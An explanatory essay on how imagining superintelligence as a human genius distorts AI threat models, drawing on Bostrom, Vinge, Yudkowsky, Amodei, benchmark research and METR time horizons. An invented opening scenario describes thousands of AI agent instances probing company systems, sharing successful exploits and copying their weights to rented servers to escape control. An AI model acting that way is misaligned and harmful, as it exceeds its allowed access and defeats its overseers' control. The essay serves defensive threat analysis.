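# Superintelligence pictured as a human genius, and how the picture distorts threat models

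## The human-genius picture and the threat models built on it

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Scientists, philosophers and novelists have written about such machines since at least the 1960s, and many of them have imagined a very clever person. This human-genius picture is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that are not human. It matters for AI safety because it shapes threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which resources, and where someone could stop it. An analyst who imagines the AI as a person will tend to list the steps a person would take and the safeguards that work on people.

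In a simple threat model, invented here for illustration, an AI at a software company acquires money and servers outside the company's control. The human-genius picture makes this AI a brilliant, scheming man shut inside the company's computers. He resents his employers and hides how able he is. He reads the staff's messages for weeks until he finds an engineer with debts, then wins her trust and talks her into giving him a password. He moves money through a few accomplices, one step at a time, and rents servers under a false name. His resources are his wits, his charm and whatever time he has before someone notices. The company has several chances to stop him. The engineer may back out, or a colleague may notice her behaving oddly. He may boast, tire or lose his nerve. If the company catches him, the plot ends, because nobody else knows all of it.

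Now suppose the AI is a language model, a system that learns to predict text and is then trained further to act as an assistant or agent. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Five thousand instances, or running copies, are doing ordinary jobs in the company. They all run from the same weights, the numbers set in training, which anyone with access can copy exactly. One instance has the job of speeding up a calculation, which gives it a reason to seek more servers even without any resentment. Together the instances already hold hundreds of passwords that their jobs require. In one night they probe thousands of small faults in the company's systems. Most attempts fail, some because of elementary mistakes, but a handful succeed, and the instances save the successful method in a shared file. Switching off the instance that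 started this does not stop the others, and switching off all five thousand is not enough if the weights have reached a rented server. However, the operation runs on chips that someone can unplug, it leaves logs, and a decoy that fools one instance will probably fool many others with the same weights.

The harm is the same in both versions, but a defender would prepare for them differently. A company facing the schemer would vet its staff and teach them to distrust flattery. If it faced the language model, it would do better to limit what each instance can access, guard the weights and monitor the channels instances use to communicate. It would also have hours to react, rather than the weeks it would have with the schemer.

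### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The modern idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the definition at the head of this section. Good and Bostrom both measure the machine's performance against that of people. Neither definition implies that the machine works like a person, though it is easy to assume that it does.

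Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace summarises in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system, and it does best on work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people do work that other animals cannot. Grace illustrates the difference between speed and number with an internet search for a fact. Someone working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the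 others, so their long-run reach is the same. Many threat models cover a shorter period, over which it matters which form the analyst has in mind.

The human-genius picture fits speed and number fairly well, since anyone can imagine a person sped up or multiplied, but it does not fit quality. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished speed from quality in a 1993 paper, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that, over years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and observed that many speculations about superintelligence seem to rest on it. Strong superhumanity would require more than speed, and he doubted that a dog's mind run at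 high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

A system may also be far ahead of people in some tasks and behind them in others. Its capability profile is the pattern of what it does well and badly across tasks, as opposed to one overall score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have very uneven profiles, and they consider this a much likelier outcome than a machine that beats people at virtually everything. If they are right, an analyst who waits for superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense will start too late, because a system might do great harm with its strengths alone. There is a complaint about the definition itself, too. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom devotes no substantial space to the nature of intelligence and uses three different conceptions of it in the course of the book. A threat model can avoid much of this trouble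 by naming the tasks that the harm requires and asking how well the system does each of them. (Whether intelligence runs along a single scale at all is a further dispute.)

### Why people imagine a person

People deal socially only with other people, so they know only human minds from daily life. *My Childhood Role Model*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes this point and also explains how he used the human picture in a story. To show how much a superintelligence could infer from very little data, he wrote about a civilisation that included thousands of Einsteins, thinking for decades. He believed a story about a machine in a box with a webcam would have failed, because readers would have asked how the machine could know what a flat image meant. They would not have credited it with even the ingenuity they would bring to the puzzle themselves. Yudkowsky chose the human picture because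 it raised readers' estimate of the machine.

Fiction strengthens the habit, since stories need characters whose motives an audience can follow. Luke Muehlhauser remarks in *Plenty of Room Above Us* that AIs in films so often have roughly human-level intelligence, and that the aliens and robots of fiction are basically humans with green skin or some special power. Bostrom complains in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that people imagine superintelligent machines as particularly clever maths nerds. He says they also assume that any disaster would begin with a hostile organisation, whereas the danger need not involve evil motives.

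Even writers who want to depict something smarter than a human find it hard to do. Vinge learned this early in his career, when he sent the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a superhuman mind and Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The reference page *Vinge's Law* reprints Vinge's account together with Yudkowsky's rewording, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To work out exactly what such a character would do, the author would have to be that smart. Likewise, someone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it does by making those moves. But a spectator may be able to predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict any of its moves.

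A written plan for an AI takeover is therefore only as good as its author's own planning. A reader who finds a hole in it has refuted only that plan, and a more capable planner might have a better one. This reasoning needs a check, because someone could use it to defend any scenario by claiming that a smarter system would surely find a way. Yudkowsky lists the tricks novelists use to get around Vinge's Law, and one is to declare that an idea that sounds good also works. People who write threat scenarios can do the same, which makes their imaginary AI look more powerful than the argument warrants.

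Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, because Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. It adds that people can study how a dog perceives the world without being able to imagine being one. The reply is fair when applied to describing a system from outside. An analyst doesn't need to guess the system's next move to estimate how many instances a data centre could run, what access they would have and which steps depend on factories or laboratories. Much of a threat model consists of such facts.

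### The country of geniuses

The best-known recent version of this picture comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he described "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would have the tools of a remote worker, carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

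Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" corrects the human-genius picture on number and speed, but still pictures each copy as a human genius. His yardstick is a Nobel laureate, his model works through tasks as a smart employee would, and its copies cooperate as humans do. He concluded that such a country would still face limits, because cells take time to grow, some of the data a scientist would need do not exist, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and laws and habits slow things down further.

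Amodei turned the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" into a threat model in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state who learns that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, have appeared somewhere in the world and can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He says the adviser should ask what the country itself intends, whether terrorists or a dictator could use it, and how much upheaval it would cause even if it traded peacefully. Fortune (2026) opened its report on the essay with this image.

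A country is in some ways a better analogy than a lone schemer, because it can divide its labour between hacking, weapons research and statecraft, and the arrest of one citizen does not stop it. But "country" also suggests a population with common interests and a government that can negotiate. Millions of instances working for different customers might have neither, which would leave no one to negotiate with or deter. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien.

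Other critics think Amodei underestimates how useful intelligence beyond the human level would be. In the online discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, participants quote an interview in which he doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. He says that biologists have to run experiments and comply with the law however clever they are, whereas in chess or Go the ceiling on useful intelligence is extremely high. One participant answers that human ability varies a great deal even among brains that all weigh three pounds and run on 20 watts, so the point of diminishing returns probably lies well beyond the human range. Others grant that a superintelligence would still need data about living things, but expect it to need far fewer experiments than people do. No one in the discussion can settle the question by observation, but the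 answer affects where to place safeguards, because control over laboratories and materials is a stronger safeguard if Amodei is right about the experiments.

### Added needs, missing advantages and borrowed weaknesses

The human-genius picture can distort a threat model by adding needs the AI may not have, omitting advantages it does have, or assigning it human weaknesses. Any of these errors can make the AI look too weak or too strong.

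The schemer in the invented case needed a grudge and an accomplice. An analyst who assumes an AI would need them too will look for warning signs that may never come, and so underrate the threat. Attributing human needs to an AI can also inflate the threat. People want to stay alive, and many want status. An analyst who assumes an AI shares those drives is assuming, without evidence, that it has a reason to fight its operators. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that evolution did not shape AI systems and that developers impose the systems' goals. A separate argument, which Amodei reports and considers far from proven, is that training on many tasks in which power is useful could teach a system to seek power. That argument has to be supported by evidence about training rather than by analogy to human ambition.

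Analysts who leave out copying and speed mostly underestimate the system, as the invented case showed. But defenders can use some of the same properties. A company can run the same test on copies of a model a thousand times with small variations, and can alter the model's weights if it dislikes the result. No investigator can do that with a human suspect. An analyst who forgets this difference will assume the system has as much privacy as a suspect and overestimate its chances of hiding a plan.

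Expecting a superintelligence to have human weaknesses such as fatigue, vanity and guilt gives a defender false comfort if it lacks them. It also draws attention away from other kinds of weakness. Someone who hears that a system proves theorems will assume it can see through a crude trick, because a person who can prove theorems usually could. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe image classifiers that identify objects reliably under a huge range of conditions but misidentify pictures altered too slightly for a human to notice. A threat model built around a human genius leaves out such failures, although they might halt an attack or cause an accident.

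### Why the comparison remains in use

Careful writers still compare AI with people because language models learn from human text. According to Amodei, who relies here on research at his own company, models acquire a vast range of humanlike motivations or "personas" from that text, and later training selects among them. If he is right, the resemblance is real and not just projected by the observer. Amodei even allows that a model might develop a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds". Every instance of the model might then play the schemer, a role learned from human writing.

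Humans are also the reference case that people understand best. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people find even the goals of an octopus hard to grasp, although octopuses, like people, have bodies and must find food and mates. Human fraud, espionage and sabotage, by contrast, have left long records, and auditors and police know a good deal about how to interrupt them. The comparison is most reliable as a lower bound. If a person working remotely could carry out some step, a system with at least that person's skill at the task and the same access could too. The comparison sets no upper bound, and analysts cannot use it to predict which easy-looking steps the system would get wrong.

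## Whether intelligence runs along one scale from mouse to Einstein and beyond

Yudkowsky has long used a diagram to argue that human genius is nowhere near the top of the range of possible minds. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he explains that people usually picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He draws a longer line, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right.

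The diagram combines the claims that the human range is narrow and that there is a great deal of room above it. Yudkowsky supports the first claim by comparing brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps some minor genetic differences separate them. Both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee. He supports the second claim by arguing that the human brain is badly suited to intellectual work. It evolved for hunting and for arguing over food, and people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

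How far Einstein is above the village idiot and how far intelligence can extend beyond Einstein are separate questions. Einstein might be far ahead of the village idiot and still far below what is possible. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky had reserved that end for something like a planet-sized computer.

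An analyst whose threat model puts Einstein at the top of the scale will underestimate what a machine could do. And if the range of human intelligence is narrow, a system might go from seeming dim to surpassing everyone before its operators have strengthened their safeguards.

### How long machines take to cross the human range

Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, illustrated this worry with hypothetical dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. Alexander had once found the argument convincing, partly because of the board game Go. By September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

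Longer records changed his mind. Katja Grace had found that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. Alexander considered several explanations:

- Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations damage people's brains to different degrees. People can then differ a lot in performance although they share a design, much as a machine runs worse when someone breaks a random part. The differences say little about how hard it would be to improve the design.
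- Bad chess players may be using very little of their brain's power, because brains evolved for other work. But people drive with abilities that did evolve for moving among objects, and self-driving cars in 2017 still seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.
- A machine may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and so average out within the human range. Alexander thought this was true, but found it surprising that the average should land there so often.
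- The human range may really be wide. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine improving at a steady rate would then spend most of its time inside the human range.

Alexander leaned, with some unease, towards the view that human intelligence spans a wide range. A wide range would give people more time while AI crossed it, but it would also mean that evolution had raised intelligence enormously in a short period, so intelligence might be easy to scale up once a system had enough of it.

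Language models revived the dispute. A critic wrote on Twitter that recent years had proved the "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein "completely wrong". Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the gap, but he put it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Some readers thought he was understating his error, since he had once expected the jump to take weeks or hours. Others answered that the diagram was about how much ability is possible in principle, so the pace of recent progress could not refute it.

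The diagram has no time axis, so it can't show how long AI would take to get from the level of an ordinary person to Einstein's. That also depends on the rate of progress, which depends on money, computing power, data and research. The fifty years computers took to cross the human range in chess could mean that the range is narrow and progress was slow, or that the range is wide and progress was faster. Language models learn from human writing, so they may quickly reach the level of ordinary text and then slow down because there is much less text by geniuses. Their pace would then reflect the supply of data more than the distance between an ordinary person and Einstein.

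The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab took a scale that combines AI models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, and used people's published scores on the same tests to place them on it. On technical and scientific benchmarks, an average person scored 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, an expert in the relevant field 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. The best models passed the average person in late 2022, the generalist in early 2024 and the expert in 2025. Extending the trend, the lab expected the best models to reach the top performers around October 2027.

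On these figures, top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people, and models need two or three years to cross each gap. That is much slower than Alexander's one day, but faster than in chess. The estimates are rough because most of the human groups have only two to four scores each. They also can't show whether Einstein is closer to the village idiot than the village idiot is to a chimpanzee, because they include no chimpanzee scores.

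The lab had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks to get a sensible order. When it put them back, the average person ranked above the experts. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense tasks, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI models, and the scale gives a lot of credit for tasks that are hard for models. The lab thinks more data on people would fix much of this, but the problem also suggests that people and machines may not belong on the same scale.

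### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence does not run along a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can handle a wider range of goals and environments. These vary enormously, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. To combine the results into one number, someone has to sort the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts, and they see no non-arbitrary way to do this. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result. They conclude that any single scale is a human construction, and that people could equally well have constructed a different one.

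An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Two systems take five tests, each marked out of 100:

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding faults in software | 95 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 65 |
| Running a week-long project | 40 | 75 |
| Persuading a stranger | 50 | 70 |
| Interpreting photographs of equipment | 35 | 70 |

If all five tasks count equally, System B leads System A by 68 to 62. An analyst worried about hacking might instead give software faults 40% of the weight, mathematics 30% and the other three tasks 10% each, which puts System A ahead by 77.5 to 65. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things. The second average could still mislead the analyst, because a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. If the attack depends on a week of steady work, System A may fail at that step however well it finds faults.

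A third system that beat both A and B on all five tasks would rank first however the tasks were weighted. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" test for superintelligence relies on this kind of comparison, so it makes sense even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the scale. Ranking requires the scale only when systems have mixed results, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to.

They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and they call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern is so different. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it also works by the same mechanisms. A chatbot that passes for a person in conversation has shown only outward familiarity, and its errors may still come from a process quite unlike human thought.

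Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that one absurd error proves little about a system's overall intelligence. A system that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far below us if intelligence were a single quantity. But if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions. Superhuman Go programs also make blunders that no human would. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they can do the other things a person with that score can usually do. Someone who relies on a single scale may therefore dismiss a capable system because it counts badly, or trust one to run a hospital because it passed an exam.

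Kelly (2017) made a similar case in *The AI Cargo Cult*, published in *WIRED*. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that superhuman AI is a kind of myth. This goes too far, because a system that beat people at every task would be smarter than humans however the tasks were weighted. Kelly thinks engineering trade-offs rule out such a system, since no design can be the best at everything. But a machine could beat people at every task without being the best possible design for any of them, particularly if it had far more computing power than a brain.

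### What the correlations between benchmarks show

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that abilities may correlate in practice. They say that a single scale loses much information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. If the correlations are strong, a few scores will predict the rest, and reversals like that of Systems A and B will be uncommon.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the correlations are fairly strong. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, or general intelligence. Researchers usually measure the pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one such sum typically captures 40–60% of the variation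 in people's scores.

AI models show the pattern at least as clearly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how its benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI therefore built its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component captures about half the variation in the underlying data. The share was higher on narrower sets of tests. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten.

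Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a long period correlate strongly whatever they measure. Krakauer corrected for this by removing the average improvement over time from each benchmark, and the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. The choice of tests also inflates this share because benchmarks overlap in what they measure, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* points out.

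There is also some evidence that the general factor has weakened. Krakauer analysed four benchmarks by period and found that the factor's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, by which time models that reason at length before answering had appeared. But the later group contained only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a change.

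Models can specialise even when a general factor is strong. After the general component, Epoch AI found a weaker, statistically borderline one that separated models good at agentic tasks from models good at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models dominated one end. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later confirmed the pattern by calculating a separate index for each subject, although the gap in mathematics had narrowed in recent versions. So which of two models with similar overall strength ranks higher can depend on whether the person ranking them cares more about software or mathematics.

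Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. It may be "deep", meaning one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. Or it may be "contingent", meaning the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes Anthropic's greater strength in coding than in mathematics as slight evidence that the factor is contingent, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

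If the factor is deep, a model that improves at mathematics will probably also improve at planning an attack, even if nobody trained it to. If the factor is contingent, a dangerous ability is more likely to lag until someone pays to develop it, so an analyst can learn something about that ability from what developers are buying. In either case, the dangerous ability still needs to be tested directly.

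### Why human correlations need not hold for machines

Psychologists still disagree about what causes *g*. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Others argue that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes, or that abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. All of these explanations concern creatures with similar brains who develop in similar ways, so they give no reason to expect that a machine that does well on one human test will do well on others. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any person but can't do anything else.

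Language models can show a general factor for reasons that don't apply to people. Krakauer observes that models are not independent draws from a population, as people roughly are. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping text, and tune them to do well on known benchmarks. These practices could make scores on different tests correlate strongly across models even if the models had little in common with human minds.

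The general factor in people may therefore differ from the one in language models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that one axis works reasonably well within each group because its members resemble one another, but that the two axes match poorly. We can safely assume that a person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about where objects are. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that AI models routinely answer questions that people find harder while failing ones people find easier. A model's high score on a human exam is thus better evidence of how it compares with other models than of which other human skills it has.

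### Why "an IQ of 1,000" has no defined meaning

People sometimes describe a superintelligence as having an IQ of 1,000 or more, but an IQ score records a person's rank among other people rather than measuring an amount of intelligence. Test designers rank people by their results, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. Someone who does better than about 98% of people gets 130. If everyone alive took a perfect test, the top scorer among eight billion would get about 195.

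An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, one person in a number with more than 780 digits would score that high, so no population could be large enough for anyone to hold that rank. Alexander mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average, and gives their IQ as "1000 or so". At 15 points per standard deviation, it would be 1,600. No test could determine which figure is right, and neither indicates what such a person could do.

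Multiplying an IQ makes no sense. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than average, because psychologists set the average at 100 by convention. If they had set it at zero, the same calculation would make that person infinitely more intelligent than average. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are also equal only by definition. Both are 15 points, but nothing outside the scale shows that they represent the same gain in intelligence.

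Epoch AI's index avoids the human ranks but has a similar problem with its units. It fits the benchmark results with this equation:

expected score = S(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When α is 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 27% is one unit below it, and one that scores 88% is two units above. But those distances depend on the curve's shape. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that other curves may fit the data equally well, and would keep the order of the models much the same while changing the gaps between them. Claims about which model is ahead are therefore safer than claims about how far ahead it is or whether progress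 is speeding up.

Epoch AI says that its index values mean nothing by themselves, and that it chose the scale so that two particular models would score 130 and 150. It does maintain that a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which is the claim that depends on the curve. It also converts index values into expected scores on particular benchmarks. An analyst can check these predictions by running the benchmark, and can use them if the benchmark resembles a step in the threat model. An IQ of 1,000 has no such conversion, so readers have to imagine what it means, and most will imagine a more capable human genius.

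## Speed, memory and editing: what software has that no genius has

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what a mind running on a computer could do that a human brain can't. He wrote before modern language models existed and had two kinds of digital mind in view. One was the upload, a hypothetical copy of a human brain in software, and the other was an artificial general intelligence that engineers design from scratch. He sorted the possible advantages into four groups:

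- **Hardware.** The mind can move to a faster computer or a larger one.
- **Self-improvement.** It can rewrite its own algorithms, add new mental parts and change what motivates it.
- **Co-operation.** It can copy itself, and the copies can share goals and skills.
- **Human handicaps.** It may lack the biases that spoil human reasoning.

Even a single system with no copies would differ from a genius in several of these ways. Current systems have some of these advantages fully and others partly, and they also have several weaknesses that no genius has.

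### Serial speed and the steps that have to wait

Serial speed is how fast a system gets through steps that must happen one after another, such as the lines of a proof. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year.

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. If a model writes 100 tokens (75 words) a second and a person speaks 150 words a minute (2.5 words a second), the model is 30 times faster. The real ratio varies a lot with the model and the hardware. It also measures speed of output rather than of useful thought, since people think faster than they talk, and a model may write thousands of words to settle something a person sees at a glance.

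Most projects include steps that faster thinking can't shorten. A program has to finish running, a parcel has to arrive, or someone has to answer an email. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, shows how much these steps matter. Sotala uses it for work split between many processors, but the same arithmetic applies whenever only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

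Here f is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and n is how many times faster that share becomes. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for the outside world, f is 0.8. If n is 30, the whole project goes 1/(0.2 + 0.8/30) times faster, or about 4.4 times. Even an infinitely fast thinker would finish it only 5 times faster. The table applies the formula to a project that would take a person a year.

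| Share of the year spent waiting | Overall speed-up | New duration | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 30 | 12 days | no limit |
| 5% | 12.2 | 30 days | 20 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 83 days | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 189 days | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 330 days | 1.1 |

Real agents fall well short of 30 times human speed in tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of tests by the research organisation METR, reports that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the software tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend heavily on who runs the model and how. It attributes much of this speed advantage to agents taking fewer actions, since they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

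Many threat models implicitly assume that an AI would carry out its plan at human speed. Suppose that a skilled team needs ten days to break into a company's network, only half a day of which is waiting. The system in the table would finish in less than a day, so a security team that reviews its logs once a week would probably discover the attack only after it was over. But if ten days of laboratory work include nine days of waiting for cells to grow, the same system would still need about nine days. The human-genius picture therefore leads analysts to underestimate the AI's speed when a plan can be carried out entirely in software. Analysts who correct for this by assuming the AI does everything 30 times faster will overestimate its speed in factories and laboratories.

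The share of time spent waiting isn't fixed, though. A system can prepare its next steps while it waits, and it may be able to replace an experiment with a simulation if a good one already exists. Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Extra computing power might help a system choose a much better experiment, even if the experiment takes just as long to run.

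Defenders can also increase the share of an attack spent waiting. If a bank holds every large transfer for 24 hours, an attacker can't shorten the delay by thinking faster. The delay helps only if a person or monitoring program examines the transfer during that time.

### Working without a break

Sotala lists procrastination, fatigue and burnout among the human problems a digital mind could escape, and he thinks an artificial general intelligence might never need boredom. Present agents can already run all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works about 40.

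An agent can easily run for a long time, but it is harder for it to make steady progress, because it may spend twenty hours building on a mistake it made in the second hour. METR measures something close to this ability with its time horizons. It gives agents more than a hundred software tasks, finds out how long human experts need for each, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It describes how difficult a task the agent can handle, and the agent may finish in a fraction of that time.

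Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its record in May 2026. The statistical uncertainty is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of the 228 tasks are as long as 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer show how far the strongest models have advanced. In January METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later it reported that agents could do nearly everything in the enlarged set and that it would need longer tasks.

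A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that an agent can do every office task that takes a person two days, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, success varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

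One large project from 2026 shows what sustained work by AI can achieve in favourable conditions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and he estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He set up about 50 automated loops in which some instances of the model wrote code, others looked for errors, and others fixed them. At their peak, the loops produced about 1,300 lines a minute. None of this first draft worked, but later loops repaired it until it ran and passed Bun's tests.

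A year is about 33 times longer than 11 days, but serial speed explains only part of the difference. As many as 64 instances worked at once, and nobody tested the estimate of a year. Sumner also planned the conversion with the model for about three hours, tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448, and spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the loops when something went wrong.

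The job also suited the model unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with a million checks made it quick to confirm whether it did. Attackers rarely have such a clear way to measure success, although they do for some parts of an attack, such as finding out whether a password works.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so outside evidence is valuable. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public. This supports Sumner's claim that the tool had used the new version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". It doesn't show that the rewrite achieved its purpose of reducing faults. Willison had also remarked that Sumner took far longer to publish his promised account than to finish the project.

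### Broad knowledge and exact records

Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about three billion words in 70 years. Developers train large language models on trillions. As a result, one model can answer questions about tax law, enzyme chemistry and obsolete programming languages, which would take several human specialists to cover.

A system's breadth of knowledge affects threat models that count how many people a plot must recruit. Human plotters who need a chemist have to find one and trust them, and police often learn of a plot at that point. A system that already has the chemist's knowledge can skip this step, unless it needs a chemist to do the lab work or lacks practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Its knowledge also ends when its training data end, unless it can search for newer material.

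A model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, and it doesn't store most of that text word for word. It may recall a famous passage exactly but invent a plausible reference for an obscure one. An agent that needs exact storage can use ordinary files. It can save ten thousand passwords or a complete record of its failed attempts to disk and read them back unchanged a year later.

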